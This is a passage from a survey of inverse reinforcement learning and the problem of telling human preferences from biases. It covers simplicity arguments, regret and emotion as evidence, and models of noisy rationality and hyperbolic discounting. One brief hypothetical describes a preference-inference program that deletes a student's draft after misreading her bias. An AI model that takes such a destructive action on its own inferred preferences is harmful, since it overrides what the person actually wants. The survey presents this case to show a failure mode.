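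Kokotajlo then argues that the case for Conjecture 9 does little to rule this out. He grants that an account of human wants and biases would be very long. But the shortest program for human behaviour is presumably very long too, because a messy brain generates that behaviour in a great variety of environments. The conjecture requires the account to be much longer than the program, so showing that the account is long is at best half of the argument.

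Any accurate program would include much of the detail about biases. In the chocolate auction, a program that only predicted bids would still have to include the shift of 1 for a high or low number. The intended pair adds the judgement that this shift is a mistake. People also express their contingent judgements, and whatever they say is part of their policy, so a program for the full policy must already produce the sentence "anchoring is a bias" at the right moments. But the program need not use that sentence to separate the planner from the reward function, so the contingency of these judgements still gives the conjecture some support.

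Kokotajlo also rejects the inference that the intended pair must be more complex because it contains more information than the policy. Any particular way of generating the policy contains more information than the policy does, because it also specifies one of the many ways to generate it. The instruction "write 01 half a million times" specifies both a million digits and a method of producing them, yet it is far shorter than the digits.

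Researchers haven't found a simple method, but Kokotajlo replies that physicists haven't finished their search for the laws of nature either, and few people conclude from this that simplicity is a poor guide to those laws. Nobody in either field searches by listing all possible programs from shortest to longest, so the failures are weak evidence about what such a search would find.

He offers one case in which simplicity seems to work. A man claims to care about the poor but gives little, gives conspicuously and chooses ineffective charities. The man may care and be making a separate error in each respect, or he may only want people, himself included, to believe that he cares. The second explanation is much simpler, and many people would accept it for that reason. But both explanations are ordinary accounts of human motives, and the example doesn't show that simplicity would pick out such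 accounts from all compatible pairs, including one in which the man wants nothing and gives by rote.

### Laws and initial conditions

Kokotajlo's broader objection is that the argument for Conjecture 9 would prove too much. Physicists explain events by combining initial conditions, C, with laws, L, which determine everything that follows. If E is the complete history of the universe, then L(C) = E, just as p(R) = π. Degenerate pairs exist here too, since C could be empty while L lists everything that happens, or C could contain the whole history while L does nothing. Both pairs are only slightly longer than the shortest program for E.

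The reasons for accepting Conjecture 9 also apply to physics. The true laws and conditions are complicated, they contain information that the history lacks, and physicists haven't finished looking for them. If the argument is sound, we can't rely on simplicity to find the laws of nature, which most philosophers of science would find hard to accept.

A degenerate pair would be useless for some questions we use physics to answer. Kokotajlo's example is whether anyone would have launched nuclear weapons if the launch codes had appeared on the internet. To answer it, we would change the conditions and apply the same laws. If the laws are just a list of what happened, changing the conditions has no effect, and we would conclude that publishing the codes would have been harmless.

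Armstrong replied that the two cases differ. Physicists want to predict what happens, including what would happen in other circumstances, and he compared this to working out a person's policy, which covers situations that never arise. He argued that a physicist with unlimited data and computing power would then be finished, while an observer of people would still have to divide the policy into wants and errors. Kokotajlo answered that the physicist would still need to separate laws from conditions to ask about the launch codes, and neither persuaded the other.

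Another participant noticed a difference that seems more important. The laws of physics apply at every moment, so a single history contains a vast number of examples of one state leading to the next. But a planner turns a whole reward function into a whole policy, and the observer sees it do so only once. To test a proposed planner as thoroughly as a proposed law, the observer would have to see how the same person behaves with different preferences.

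One commenter would be "astonished" to learn that people have a reward function in their heads and that trying to maximise it drives their behaviour. Physics, in the commenter's view, really does work by simple laws that stay the same whatever the starting point. The commenter accepted that the shortest combination of laws and conditions might also fail on questions like the one about the launch codes, but would attribute any success to physics working this way.

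If this is right, the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis is probably false. The shortest program for a person's behaviour would then have no part that serves as her reward function, and turning it into a planner and a reward function would take extra code. The indifferent pair needs very little extra code, while a sensible account would have to impose a division that the program lacks. Armstrong's view also supports this conclusion, since he regards the division into planner and reward as a way we choose to treat an agent, not a natural fact about it. He adds that this division seems simple to us only because we already have a theory of mind, an ability to interpret other people that is very hard to write as code.

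### Two zipped files

Armstrong defends the conjecture mainly through an analogy for the bias function. He imagines two files, both compressed as far as possible. One unpacks into a picture, which represents the policy. The other unpacks into the same picture and a second, intricate one, which represents the bias function. If the second picture is at least partly independent of the first, the file that contains both must be larger. A degenerate pair is like the smaller file because its bias function is almost blank, and the intended pair is like the larger one.

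Kokotajlo objects that this assumes what it is supposed to show. If the second picture were a mirror image of the first, adding it would take only an instruction to reflect the first. Similarly, if the shortest program for the policy already runs the intended planner on the intended reward function, specifying the bias function takes only a few more instructions. Armstrong accepts that a simple route from policy to bias function might exist, but he thinks that nobody having found one is evidence against it. How strong that evidence is depends on how likely people were to find such a route if it existed. If the route involves the shortest program for a human being's behaviour, they have had little chance to find it.

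A footnote to Armstrong's reply suggests measuring the missing information by counting the programs that generate the policy and are no longer than the shortest program that generates both the policy and the bias function. If there are n such programs, an observer who knows the policy needs log₂ n bits to pick out the right one. That is 10 bits for 1,024 programs and about 20 for a million. The number of such programs for a human being is unknown.

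*Preferences and biases, the information argument* makes the case more briefly. A person's preferences and biases together contain more information than her behaviour, even her full policy, so normative assumptions have to supply the rest. An AI system that already understood human concepts might need only one such assumption, that a given collection of psychology research is roughly true. A reader asked whether this would really lead to the right assumptions. The reply was that it would not, but that it would probably get much closer than other approaches and might be refined.

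The information argument gives convincing reason to think that the policy alone is not enough. It doesn't settle whether simplicity would be enough, because the observer adds the rule "choose the shortest pair" to the policy. That rule is easy to state, and if the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis is true, it selects the intended pair without any psychology research.

Armstrong is less worried about the three degenerate pairs than about others that are almost as degenerate, such as mixtures of the indifferent and greedy pairs. Two bits of information would exclude the first three, since two bits are enough to choose one option out of four, but the others would then take their place. Excluding those takes more information, and Armstrong expects that an observer who has excluded every such pair will have more or less specified the intended one by hand. Kokotajlo replies that if the intended pair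 is the shortest, a search that starts with the shortest descriptions will reach it first.

### How much ten bits matter

Under the usual simplicity prior, a pair that is c bits longer than another gets 2⁻ᶜ times its weight, so a pair 10 bits longer gets 1/1,024 of the weight. Suppose that the only candidates are the intended pair and the three degenerate pairs, and that the degenerate pairs are equally long.

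| Length of the intended pair compared with each degenerate pair | Probability of the intended pair |
|---|---|
| 10 bits shorter | 99.7% |
| 1 bit shorter | 40% |
| The same | 25% |
| 1 bit longer | 14% |
| 10 bits longer | 0.03% |

If c is 10, every row of the table is consistent with Proposition 7. In a short talk, Armstrong said that the simplest explanations of human behaviour tend to be ones like "humans are fully rational". He may well be right, but proving it would take a result that rules out the top two rows.

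If the intended pair is shorter by only 1 bit, the result also depends on the observer's procedure. She picks the intended pair if she simply takes the shortest description, but if she weighs all the candidates by their probability, she still thinks it more likely than not that one of the degenerate pairs is right.

One commenter tried counting rivals instead of measuring lengths. If N pairs are about as complex as the right one, the right one has about a 1 in N chance of being the simplest, which is close to zero when N is large. Kokotajlo replied that similar complexity is not the same complexity. Adding an arbitrary twist to a good theory gives another that is nearly as simple, but a search for the simplest theory won't choose the twisted version. If each twist adds 10 bits, it takes 1,024 twisted versions to match the weight of the original. The commenter's estimate works only if the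 right pair is no more likely than its rivals to be the simplest, which is part of what the two sides dispute.

In most uses of simplicity, evidence soon corrects a 10-bit error in the prior. Suppose a physicist's prior favours the wrong law by 1,024 to 1. Ten observations that are each twice as likely under the right law will bring the odds to even, and further observations will favour it. Observing an agent can't correct the prior, because compatible pairs all predict the same behaviour. The choice of programming language has a lasting effect for the same reason. A change of language that makes one pair 10 bits longer relative to another could permanently reverse the conclusion.

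### A reward function and its negative

By Proposition 8, the description lengths of the intended pair and its reverse differ by at most c bits, so the odds between them can't exceed 2ᶜ to 1 in either direction. If c is 10, the probability of the intended pair, compared with its reverse alone, may be anything from about 0.1% to 99.9%. Simplicity might therefore still tell a reward function from its negative, even though the two pairs have "comparable complexity".

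For the misled shopper and her reverse, the two lengths seem about equal. If R and −R are equally likely, each action's expected reward under R is cancelled by its expected reward under −R, so a program that acts for the shopper has no reason to prefer one order to another.

Kokotajlo thinks that this argument, too, would prove too much, because we can reverse the parts of any theory so that the changes cancel, yet simplicity still works in other fields. Armstrong replies that simplicity's success elsewhere shows only that preference inference is different.

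If everyone agreed to call electrons positive and protons negative, and adjusted the equations to match, every prediction would stay the same. Nobody needs to know which version is right, because engineers use only the predictions. A program that infers preferences in order to help someone, however, uses the reward function without the planner. The intended pair and its reverse predict the same behaviour from the shopper but imply different preferences, so the program needs to know which pair is right to order the chocolate she likes.

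One bit of information would be enough to choose between the two. An observer could supply it by assuming that people more often choose what they like than what they dislike. That assumption is hard to doubt, but it is normative and doesn't follow from a preference for short programs.

### What is still undecided

Kokotajlo does not believe the hypothesis he defends. He suspects that description length alone is the wrong measure for a finite mind, because it ignores running time. A very short program could simulate an entire universe until its inhabitants wrote out someone's policy in enormous letters, and then copy it. That program might be shorter than any sensible account of the person. He thinks a measure that penalised slow programs might do better, but he isn't sure.

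Kokotajlo also expects future theories of the brain to explain behaviour with many components that don't fall neatly into a planner and a reward function. People would then have to decide which components an AI system should respect and which it should try to improve on. He thinks this may require a philosophical debate about what rationality is, and in that sense he is confident that simplicity is insufficient.

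Propositions 7 and 8 are the only claims about simplicity that are proved. The claim that the bias function adds much more than c bits to the policy is supported only by an argument, which is fairly plausible if the brain has no separate part that acts as a reward function. It is still unknown whether the intended pair is the shortest, and by what margin. Comparing the lengths directly is unrealistic, because no general procedure can compute description length and nobody has written down the intended pair for even one person.

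## Assuming which choices are mistakes

People constantly judge what others want and how they go wrong, and they mostly agree. Since behaviour and simplicity don't settle these judgements, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions that they did not learn from observation. An observer who could write down even a few of these assumptions could rule out many of the pairs compatible with the behaviour.

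### Regret

People often feel regret and say they wish something had turned out differently. *Normative assumptions: regret* considers treating such feelings and statements as true information about what a person wants. "Regret" here has its everyday meaning, not the formal loss it has meant so far.

Armstrong's example is a person who has an equal chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone and then says whether she is happy with her gift. She says "happy" if she gets the sword and "unhappy" if she gets the iPhone. Four numbers, any of which may be negative, describe her reward function:

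- α is how much more she values the sword than the iPhone.
- β is how much more she values saying "happy" than saying "unhappy", whichever gift she has.
- γ is an extra value of saying "happy" when she has the sword.
- δ is an extra value of saying "happy" when she has the iPhone.

At this stage her words are just sounds that she may like or dislike making. If she is perfectly rational, saying "happy" about the sword must be worth at least as much to her as saying "unhappy", so β + γ ≥ 0. For the iPhone it must be worth no more, so β + δ ≤ 0. Together these give

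γ ≥ −β ≥ δ

If she is perfectly anti-rational and always takes the worse action, the inequalities point the other way:

γ ≤ −β ≤ δ

Neither condition includes α. She doesn't choose the gift, so her behaviour shows only what she likes to say about it.

If we now assume that her words truly report whether she got what she wanted, α must be at least 0 under both planners. So we know that she doesn't prefer the iPhone, but not whether she is rational. She might want the sword and want to lie about it, but be so bad at lying that she tells the truth.

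We can learn more by letting her influence which gift she gets. If she tries to get the sword and then says she is happy with it, she is rational about getting gifts. She could still be anti-rational about speaking, but a planner that is rational in one kind of decision and anti-rational in another takes longer to describe than one that is rational in both. If she behaves the same way in many variants of the experiment, a preference for short descriptions favours the account on which she is rational in both. Simplicity alone isn't enough, because reversing both the planner and the reward function barely changes the length of the description. We also need the assumption about regret, which excludes the reversed account, in which α is negative.

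Regret can also be evidence about the planner. Someone who wishes she had received the sword is unhappy with an outcome, but if she says "I knew it was the wrong decision when I made it", she is criticising her own choice. *Normative assumptions: answers, emotions, and narratives* suggests that regrets of this second kind help people to see themselves as partly irrational.

Expressions of regret can easily mislead, however. If the iPhone came from a beloved but formal relative, the recipient may say she is delighted with it even if she isn't. One commenter imagined a person who regrets every choice. If she says she is unhappy with both the sword and the iPhone, the assumption implies that each is worse than the other. This is possible only if she is indifferent between them, but she may care a great deal which one she gets.

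Trusting regret only in suitable contexts would require a long and complicated description of those contexts. Without one, we could use context to dismiss any awkward remark, which brings back the problem of telling errors from wants. Armstrong thinks the rule that stated regret is often correct is still useful. He adds that we would need to balance it with other assumptions, because a program that relied on it alone would try to minimise regret, perhaps by never giving anyone a choice to regret.

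### Answers to questions

We could also ask people what they want. If the shopper says that she would have enjoyed the dark bar more and that the label put her off, we can discard the label-lover explanation, provided she is honest and understands herself.

Because people sometimes lie, a program might learn to ignore lies by training on a database of statements that people have labelled as true or false. But people can also lie when they label statements. A man who falsely says he isn't racist may also say that he was telling the truth. If other people label his statements instead, their own biases will affect how the program corrects for his.

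Even honest answers vary for reasons that seem to have little to do with what a person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann cite several findings from psychology:

- People's assessments of their own values can change with the order of the questions.
- Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a well-known puzzle about choosing between gambles. Their participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds when the researchers argued for one of the answers.
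- Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour.
- People are partly blind to their own biases.

An account of someone's preferences that relied on answers to questions would depend partly on who answered and how the interviewer asked them. Armstrong considers defining human values as whatever a program would learn from a large collection of such answers, including answers about other answers. He thinks this definition isn't useless but "probably has some hideous edge case failures".

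### Emotions, narratives and three cases of anchoring

Emotions can help us decide which answers to believe. *Using lying to detect human values* (2018) describes people who claim values they don't have and give themselves away by grimacing or hesitating. If we assume that these signs accompany false claims, we can rule out explanations in which these people want what they claim to want. The assumption will sometimes fail, since nervous people also hesitate when they tell the truth and practised liars may not hesitate at all.

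We also tend to take strong emotion as a sign that a choice involves something the person cares about. Armstrong illustrates this with three versions of the anchoring experiment. In the usual version, the buyer hears an irrelevant number before making an offer. In the second, the seller compliments or insults the buyer instead. In the third, the buyer also knows the whole world will see the compliment or insult and the decision that follows.

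Armstrong hasn't run these experiments, but he would bet that people pay more after a compliment than after an insult. The behaviour would then have the same form in every version, because the price changes with a detail unrelated to the product. In a similar series, he replaces the public insult with a change in how the chocolates taste. The table combines the two series.

| What changes between two sales | Armstrong's view of the difference in price |
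|---|---|
| An irrelevant number is high or low | A bias |
| The seller is pleasant or rude in private | Debatable |
| The seller is pleasant or rude in public | Perfectly rational |
| The chocolates are delicious or disgusting | A preference |

Here too, we can't tell the biases from the preferences by the prices alone. We sort them by what we believe people care about, which includes flavour but not random numbers. Rudeness is harder to classify because people disagree about whether it should matter to someone buying chocolate.

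Armstrong explains these judgements through narratives, the stories people tell about themselves and others. In these stories, a few complex emotions, such as shame and joy, account for a wide range of behaviour. Refusing to pay full price to someone who has just insulted you in public fits a story about pride, but paying more because of a random number doesn't fit any familiar story. People tend to regard small, isolated preferences as quirks or compulsions, which they could lose without changing who they are. If we treat narratives as evidence, we can discard reward functions that consist of many small, unrelated tastes.

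A program that relies on narratives will occasionally exclude a taste that someone really has. Economists and philosophers often show that a pattern of choices is irrational by describing a "money pump", a series of trades that a person accepts one at a time, only to end up with what she started with and less money. But the commenter who imagined someone paying for the pleasure of being anchored objected that a person might also enjoy going round in circles. Hardly anyone has such a taste, but the program would overlook it in someone who did. Narratives are also vague and inconsistent, and Armstrong expects different people and cultures to resolve the inconsistencies very differently.

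He nevertheless suggests teaching an AI system to recognise the main emotions and narratives before it interprets people's answers. He admits that this still relies on people's answers, because people would have to label the emotions. But he suspects that the system would make fewer bizarre errors than one that drew its own categories from the answers. He offers no experimental evidence for this.

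### Short assumptions and complicated rewards

With so many exceptions, it may seem that an adequate set of assumptions would have to be as complicated as human preferences themselves. Armstrong has a formal example in which this isn't so. The agent is a computer program, and the assumption is a rule for searching its code for three things:

- a piece of code, C_R, that takes in the history of events so far and returns a number
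- a piece of code, C_p, that takes in C_R and the history and returns an action
- a guarantee that the program chooses its actions by running C_p on C_R and the history.

If the search finds all three, the rule returns the reward function that C_R computes. Otherwise it returns a reward of 0 for everything.

This rule might take a page to write, even if C_R is millions of lines long, because the details of the reward function are already in the agent's code and the rule only has to locate them. Similarly, an assumption about regret takes one sentence to state, because the details come from everything that people say they regret.

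The rule doesn't work for every program. No general procedure can check what an arbitrary program does (Rice's theorem), and a programmer could also disguise the code. The rule would return 0 for a human brain. Armstrong hopes for a longer rule designed for humans, which could include many assumptions about how people work because its results for other agents wouldn't matter. He sees no reason in principle why this rule would have to be as complicated as the reward function it returned.

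It doesn't follow that anyone can find the right rule. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rules of 1,000 bits, and we can't tell from behaviour which is right. Wrong rules can be just as short. The rule behind the greedy pair is shorter than Armstrong's, and for a human it also produces a very complicated reward function.

Even the rule in the example can go wrong, because it doesn't check whether C_p selects the option with the highest number or the lowest. Suppose a delivery program calculates the cost of each route and takes the cheapest. The rule would treat the calculated costs as rewards, which would imply that the program prefers the most expensive route. We notice this mistake because we already know what delivery programs are for. To notice a similar mistake about people, we would have to compare the rule's results with our own judgements about what people want, and those judgements vary in all the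 ways described above.

### Comparing what people do with what they approve of

In a comment on *Learning human preferences*, Sammy Martin proposed a way to make fewer such assumptions. An AI system would observe what a person does and also ask which actions she approves of, whether she or the system suggests them. What she does may differ from what she approves of. For example, people tend to give less weight to the future when they act than when they state their preferences.

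Martin assumes that a person has the same beliefs and preferences when she acts as when she approves, but sometimes different biases. Any difference between what she does and what she approves of must then come from bias.

A small calculation shows how much we could learn from this comparison. Let v be how strongly someone prefers exercise to television, with a negative number if she prefers television. Her actions reflect v plus a bias a, and her approval reflects v plus a bias b. Suppose that

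v + a = −3 and v + b = 1

She watches television but approves of exercise. Subtracting one equation from the other gives a − b = −4, so at least one of the biases isn't zero. She may prefer exercise (v = 1) and act on impulse, or she may prefer television (v = −3) and approve of exercise because it sounds respectable. To choose between these explanations, we need another assumption. Martin suggests that what people approve of is typically less biased than what they do, or at least differently biased.

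We would also miss any bias that affects actions and approval equally, since it cancels out when we subtract one from the other. If an irrelevant number changes the price a person pays and the price she thinks reasonable by the same amount, we won't detect the anchoring.

Preferences may also change between acting and approving. Approving is itself an action, and a person may have reasons to approve of something that have nothing to do with it, as when the recipient thanks her relative for the iPhone. Martin argues that we would still learn something unless preferences and beliefs changed more than biases did. He expects people would still have to label some examples of bias, though perhaps many fewer, and regards the number as an empirical question. When he wrote the comment in 2020, he knew of no research that used the difference between actions and approval this way.

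### Inferring mistakes and preferences from bets

Economists had already been working on a similar problem. In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007), Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin drop revealed preference's assumption that people choose rationally, and try to infer a person's mistakes and preferences together. They start with a situation where her preferences are obvious and infer her beliefs from her choices there. They then use those beliefs to interpret her choices when her preferences are less obvious.

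In their example, a person chooses between bets on the next flip of a coin.

| Flips she has just seen | Bet she chooses | Bet she turns down |
|---|---|---|
| None | $120 for heads, $90 for tails | $85 for heads, $120 for tails |
| Three heads | $85 for heads, $120 for tails | $120 for heads, $90 for tails |

After three heads, she chooses a bet that pays $30 more if the coin lands tails but $35 less if it lands heads. This makes sense only if she thinks tails is more likely. After three tails, she makes a similar bet on heads. She seems to be committing the gambler's fallacy, the belief that after a run of one result the other is "due". With a fair coin, this mistake costs her $2.50 on average.

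She then makes some bets for fruit. After three heads, she prefers a bet that gives her four apples for heads and four oranges for tails to one that gives her five oranges for heads and five apples for tails. If we assumed that she was rational, we might conclude that a run of heads makes her want less fruit. But we know that she expects tails, so she is accepting less fruit for what she thinks is a better chance of getting oranges. She must therefore like oranges more than apples.

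This inference assumes that money is worth the same to her however the coin lands, which Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, call "painfully reasonable". Without this assumption, we could say she is rational and simply enjoys betting on tails after a run of heads. Kőszegi and Rabin accept that a rational explanation of this kind is always available. They prefer the gambler's fallacy because it predicts what she will do in other situations, whereas the rational explanation needs a new and peculiar taste for each one. This is a good reason to prefer it as a theory of her behaviour. But Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Choices, situations, and happiness*, acknowledge that only psychological interpretation can distinguish a mistake from a rational choice.

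The same article proves that choices can't reveal which situations are best for a person even if we know she is rational. Someone who always shares her money when she has the chance may enjoy sharing, or she may share only because she would feel guilty otherwise. If she shares out of guilt, she would be happier without the chance. We can't find out by asking whether she wants the chance, because saying no would be a way of refusing to share and would make her feel guilty too.

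Kőszegi and Rabin therefore want economists to also use other evidence, such as happiness surveys. They cite a study by Jonathan Gruber and Sendhil Mullainathan, who found that people likely to smoke were happier in places with higher tobacco taxes. A government that trusted this finding could raise the tax without deciding whether smoking is a mistake. It would still have to assume that people's survey answers reflect how well their lives are going.

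Economists have since done much more research that allows for imperfect choices. In *Behavioral Incentive Compatibility and Empirically Informed Welfare Analysis*, Rees-Jones (2024) offers an introductory guide to one approach and argues that its value "no longer needs to be taken on faith".

The assumption about money can fail outside simple examples. An investor who owns shares will be poorer if the market falls, so an extra dollar will probably be worth more to her then. She may bet on a fall to protect herself, even if she doesn't think one is likely.

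It can also be clear that someone has made a mistake but unclear what the mistake was. Kőszegi and Rabin describe a pregnant woman who predicts that she will give birth without an anaesthetic and would choose to do so now. When the time comes, she asks for one. There are at least two plausible explanations for her wrong prediction. She may have underestimated how much the pain would change her preferences, which is called projection bias. Heroin addicts seem to make a similar error, since they offer less for a future dose of a substitute drug when they aren't craving it than when they are. If this explains the woman's prediction, she really wants the anaesthetic. But she may instead have overestimated her self-control, in which case her earlier plan reflects what she wants and the pain has made her abandon it. The two explanations imply opposite things about what her doctors should do. Kőszegi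 and Rabin suggest looking for other situations in which the explanations predict different behaviour.

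## Assuming a model of how the agent errs

If we label mistakes one at a time, we learn nothing about unlabelled choices. Most working methods instead make a broader assumption by fixing a formula for the planner in advance. They then look for the reward function for which the planner's policy best matches the agent's behaviour. This makes behaviour evidence about the agent's preferences, but how reliable the inferred reward function is depends on how well the formula describes the agent.

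### Noisy rationality

The most common formula is *noisy rationality*, also called Boltzmann rationality. In situation s, the agent takes action a with probability

P(a | s) ∝ exp(α Q(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a now and acts as well as possible afterwards. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and the probabilities of all the actions are scaled to add up to 1. The number α sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. At α = 0 it chooses at random, and as α grows it approaches perfect rationality.

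With two options, the logarithm of the odds of choosing one over the other is α times the difference in their values. If α is 1 and milk chocolate is worth 1 more to the shopper than dark, she takes milk about 73% of the time. If it is worth 3 more, she takes it about 95% of the time, so she makes large mistakes less often than small ones. An observer who knows that α is 1 can also infer the difference in value from her choices. If she takes milk nine times out of ten, the difference must be ln 9, or about 2.2.

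Armstrong and Mindermann note that noisy rationality fits human behaviour on various data sets better than perfect rationality does. They point out that it is one specific planner, so an observer who assumes it gives that planner all the prior probability.

The assumption that people are noisily rational is normative. It implies that a person wants whatever she does most often, and that anything else she does is a mistake. Purchases cannot show that α is positive, however many we observe, because reversing the signs of both α and the rewards leaves one-off choices unchanged. Purchases also cannot show that errors are random. The misled shopper buys milk every time the wrappers are printed, and under a noisily rational model this is strong evidence that she prefers milk when it is labelled "sweet".

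Random errors average out with more data, but a systematic error looks more like a preference each time the person repeats it. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model could predict this person's smoking well and still be wrong about what they value.

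### Hyperbolic discounting

One systematic error has a simple formula of its own. People give less weight to rewards that arrive later, and under *hyperbolic discounting* a reward's present value is

value / (1 + k × delay)

where k sets how steeply the person discounts. Let k be 1, and suppose she can have a reward of 6 after 3 steps or a reward of 10 after 5 steps.

| When she chooses | Reward of 6 | Reward of 10 | She prefers |
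|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6 / (1 + 3) = 1.5 | 10 / (1 + 5) = 1.67 | The larger |
| Three steps later | 6 / (1 + 0) = 6 | 10 / (1 + 2) = 3.33 | The smaller |

Neither reward has changed, but she abandons her plan when the smaller one is in front of her. People behave like this with money. They may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, and then take the $100 when the thirtieth day comes.

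Most work on inverse reinforcement learning assumes *exponential* discounting, which multiplies a reward by a factor γ for each step of delay. With exponential discounting, the larger reward's present value is 10γ²/6 times the smaller one's at both moments in the table, so the person never changes her mind. Exponential discounting is the only kind that always prevents such changes of mind.

An observer who models her as noisily rational, without discounting, will misinterpret her second choice. If α is 1, she takes the smaller reward about 94% of the time, because its present value is higher by 2.67. If the observer knows that the smaller reward is worth 6, he will infer that the larger one is worth only 3.33, which is its discounted value rather than its real value. If he then had to give her one of the two rewards immediately, he would choose the smaller one, with a regret of 4.

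His model still fails if he adds exponential discounting. To explain the second choice with a reward of 10, he needs γ to be about 0.58. But at that rate the larger reward is worth 0.64 at the start and the smaller one 1.15, so she should have preferred the smaller one from the start. He has to treat either her plan or her lapse as noise.

The hyperbolic model avoids this by treating the discount as part of the planner. An observer could instead put the discount in the reward function and say that she really wants immediate treats much more than later ones, so calling her lapse an error is again a normative assumption.

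The discount formula is also not a complete planner, because it doesn't determine how she plans for her own changes of mind. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate this with a gym. Buying a membership costs 1, exercising costs 16 at the next step, and the benefit of 30 comes a step later. With k = 1, the whole plan looks worthwhile at the start:

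−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

Once she has paid, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and going home is worth 0. Her behavior depends on which of three kinds of planner she is. If she is *resolute*, she sticks to her first plan, so she buys the membership and exercises. If she is *naive*, she doesn't foresee that she will change her mind, so she buys the membership and goes home. If she is *sophisticated*, she foresees the change and never buys the membership. All three planners have the same reward function and the same k, but an observer who assumed consistent planning might conclude that the sophisticated one doesn't care much about fitness and that the naive one enjoys paying for memberships.

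### Inferring biases and preferences together

Evans and colleagues inferred k and the type of planner instead of fixing them in advance. Their program compared many combinations of a utility function (their term for the reward function), a set of beliefs, a value of k, a noise level and a type of planner, which could be naive, sophisticated or free of discounting. It treated every value in a limited range as equally likely at first, then calculated the probability of each combination given a person's route around a small grid of restaurants.

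Alice sets out on the shortest path to a vegetarian cafe, passes a donut shop and goes in. Her behavior makes little sense if she wanted donuts, because the same chain has a shop nearer to where she started, or if she wanted the cafe, because she never got there. But a naive hyperbolic discounter might behave this way. If Alice is one, she must value the cafe more than the donuts, or she wouldn't have set out for it, but not so much more that she could walk past the shop. Her behavior therefore puts both a lower and an upper limit on how much she likes the cafe. Beth, a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, takes a longer route to the cafe that avoids the donut shop.

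Evans and colleagues then compared the program's conclusions with people's. They told 120 people that the walker knew the area, and showed them earlier trips that suggested the walker liked the cafe. These people gave their highest ratings to explanations in which Alice gave in to temptation and Beth avoided it. Other participants saw one of the routes without this background and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned temptation less often than false beliefs or ordinary preferences. For example, Alice might not have known that the nearer donut shop was open, and Beth might have been heading for a noodle shop that turned out to be closed. The program's three most plausible kinds of explanation for each route matched the participants'.

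In the last experiment, the walker ate donuts on two trips and reached the cafe by the longer route on a third. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that this person preferred the cafe, while a version without time inconsistency favoured the donuts. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% chose the cafe, plus or minus 7 percentage points. That range includes an even split, so the result is only weak evidence that people consider more than what someone chooses most often when they infer preferences.

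These experiments test whether the program's judgements match people's. They can't show whether people judge correctly, and Evans and colleagues say that finding a different standard to test against is a priority for further work. Agreement with people may be enough for an observer who wants to copy ordinary human judgement.

A bias can even help an observer infer someone's preferences, if the observer understands it. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) describes a person choosing which way to move near a hole, with one reward above her and another below. A rational person would move away from the hole whichever reward was larger, so her choice would reveal nothing about the rewards. An optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. An observer who knows she is optimistic learns which reward she prefers, but one who assumes she is rational would have trouble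 explaining why she went near the hole.

All of this requires a list of possible biases. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss deriving one from the limits of human computation, on the theory that many apparent errors are efficient shortcuts in the environments where people evolved. They think this would be extremely difficult in practice. It would also require assuming that people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they say is certainly false.

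### Learning the planner from data

A wrong guess about an agent's bias can be worse than no guess. A student who allows a month for a paper that she expects to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline, probably underestimated the work. A program that attributed her behaviour to hyperbolic discounting might infer that she enjoys writing through the night, and delete her draft so that she would have to write it again. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) give this example in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, where they try to learn the planner from data instead of choosing one.

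In this approach, the planner is a neural network that takes in a map and a reward function and returns a policy. If the rewards are known, training can adjust the network until its policies match a person's. Once the network is trained, the same procedure can hold it fixed and adjust the rewards instead.

Because of Theorem 1, this can't work without further assumptions. Shah and colleagues first assumed that a person plans in the same way in sufficiently similar tasks. That rules out a planner with a separate peculiarity for every task, but not one that minimises the reverse of the true reward function. They therefore added one of two other assumptions:

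- The observer already knows what the person wants in some tasks. The network learns the planner from those tasks and then infers the rewards in the others.
- The person is close to optimal. The network first learns to imitate a perfect planner, and then adjusts its planning and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

Both are normative assumptions. The first supplies some of the person's preferences directly, and the second assumes that most of what people do is not a mistake.

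The tests used simulated people on random 14 × 14 grids with seven rewarding or harmful squares. There were six kinds of planner: optimal, naive, sophisticated, short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident. Each had one version that always took the action it rated highest and another with random noise. The score is the true reward that a perfect planner would collect if it relied on the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum possible. The table averages the results for each group of planners.

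| Method | Without noise | With noise | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume optimality, exact planner | 96 | 48 | 72 |
| Assume optimality, neural network | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Assume noisy rationality, neural network | 75 | 85 | 80 |
| Learn from tasks with known rewards | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Learn, starting near optimality | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Learn, with neither assumption | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Both learning methods did better overall than either fixed assumption, but Shah and colleagues concluded that the neural network's errors outweigh the benefit of learning. They based this on optimal people, for whom an exact planner recovered 98% of the reward and the learning methods less than 90%. The exact planner also did better than the learning methods for the other noiseless planners, including the biased ones, but it did far worse with noise. The conclusion therefore seems too pessimistic for people who make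 random slips as well as systematic errors, as most people presumably do.

The version in the last row assumes only that people plan alike in similar tasks. It collected almost no reward but predicted behaviour best. When the walls moved and the rewards stayed the same, it predicted 72% of the optimal person's actions, and the version that started near optimality predicted 64%. The exact planner, which had recovered this person's preferences best, was the worst predictor, at 26%. High accuracy is difficult here because several actions are often equally good.

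### What choices reveal about discounting

Researchers often choose the discount factor γ more or less arbitrarily. An observer cannot estimate both γ and the rewards from the agent's choices without a further restriction, even if the agent is noisily rational and the observer knows α.

To see why, take the observed probabilities and find values Q(s, a) that produce them, which is always possible if every action has some chance. Then pick any γ and set

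R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[max Q(s′, b)]

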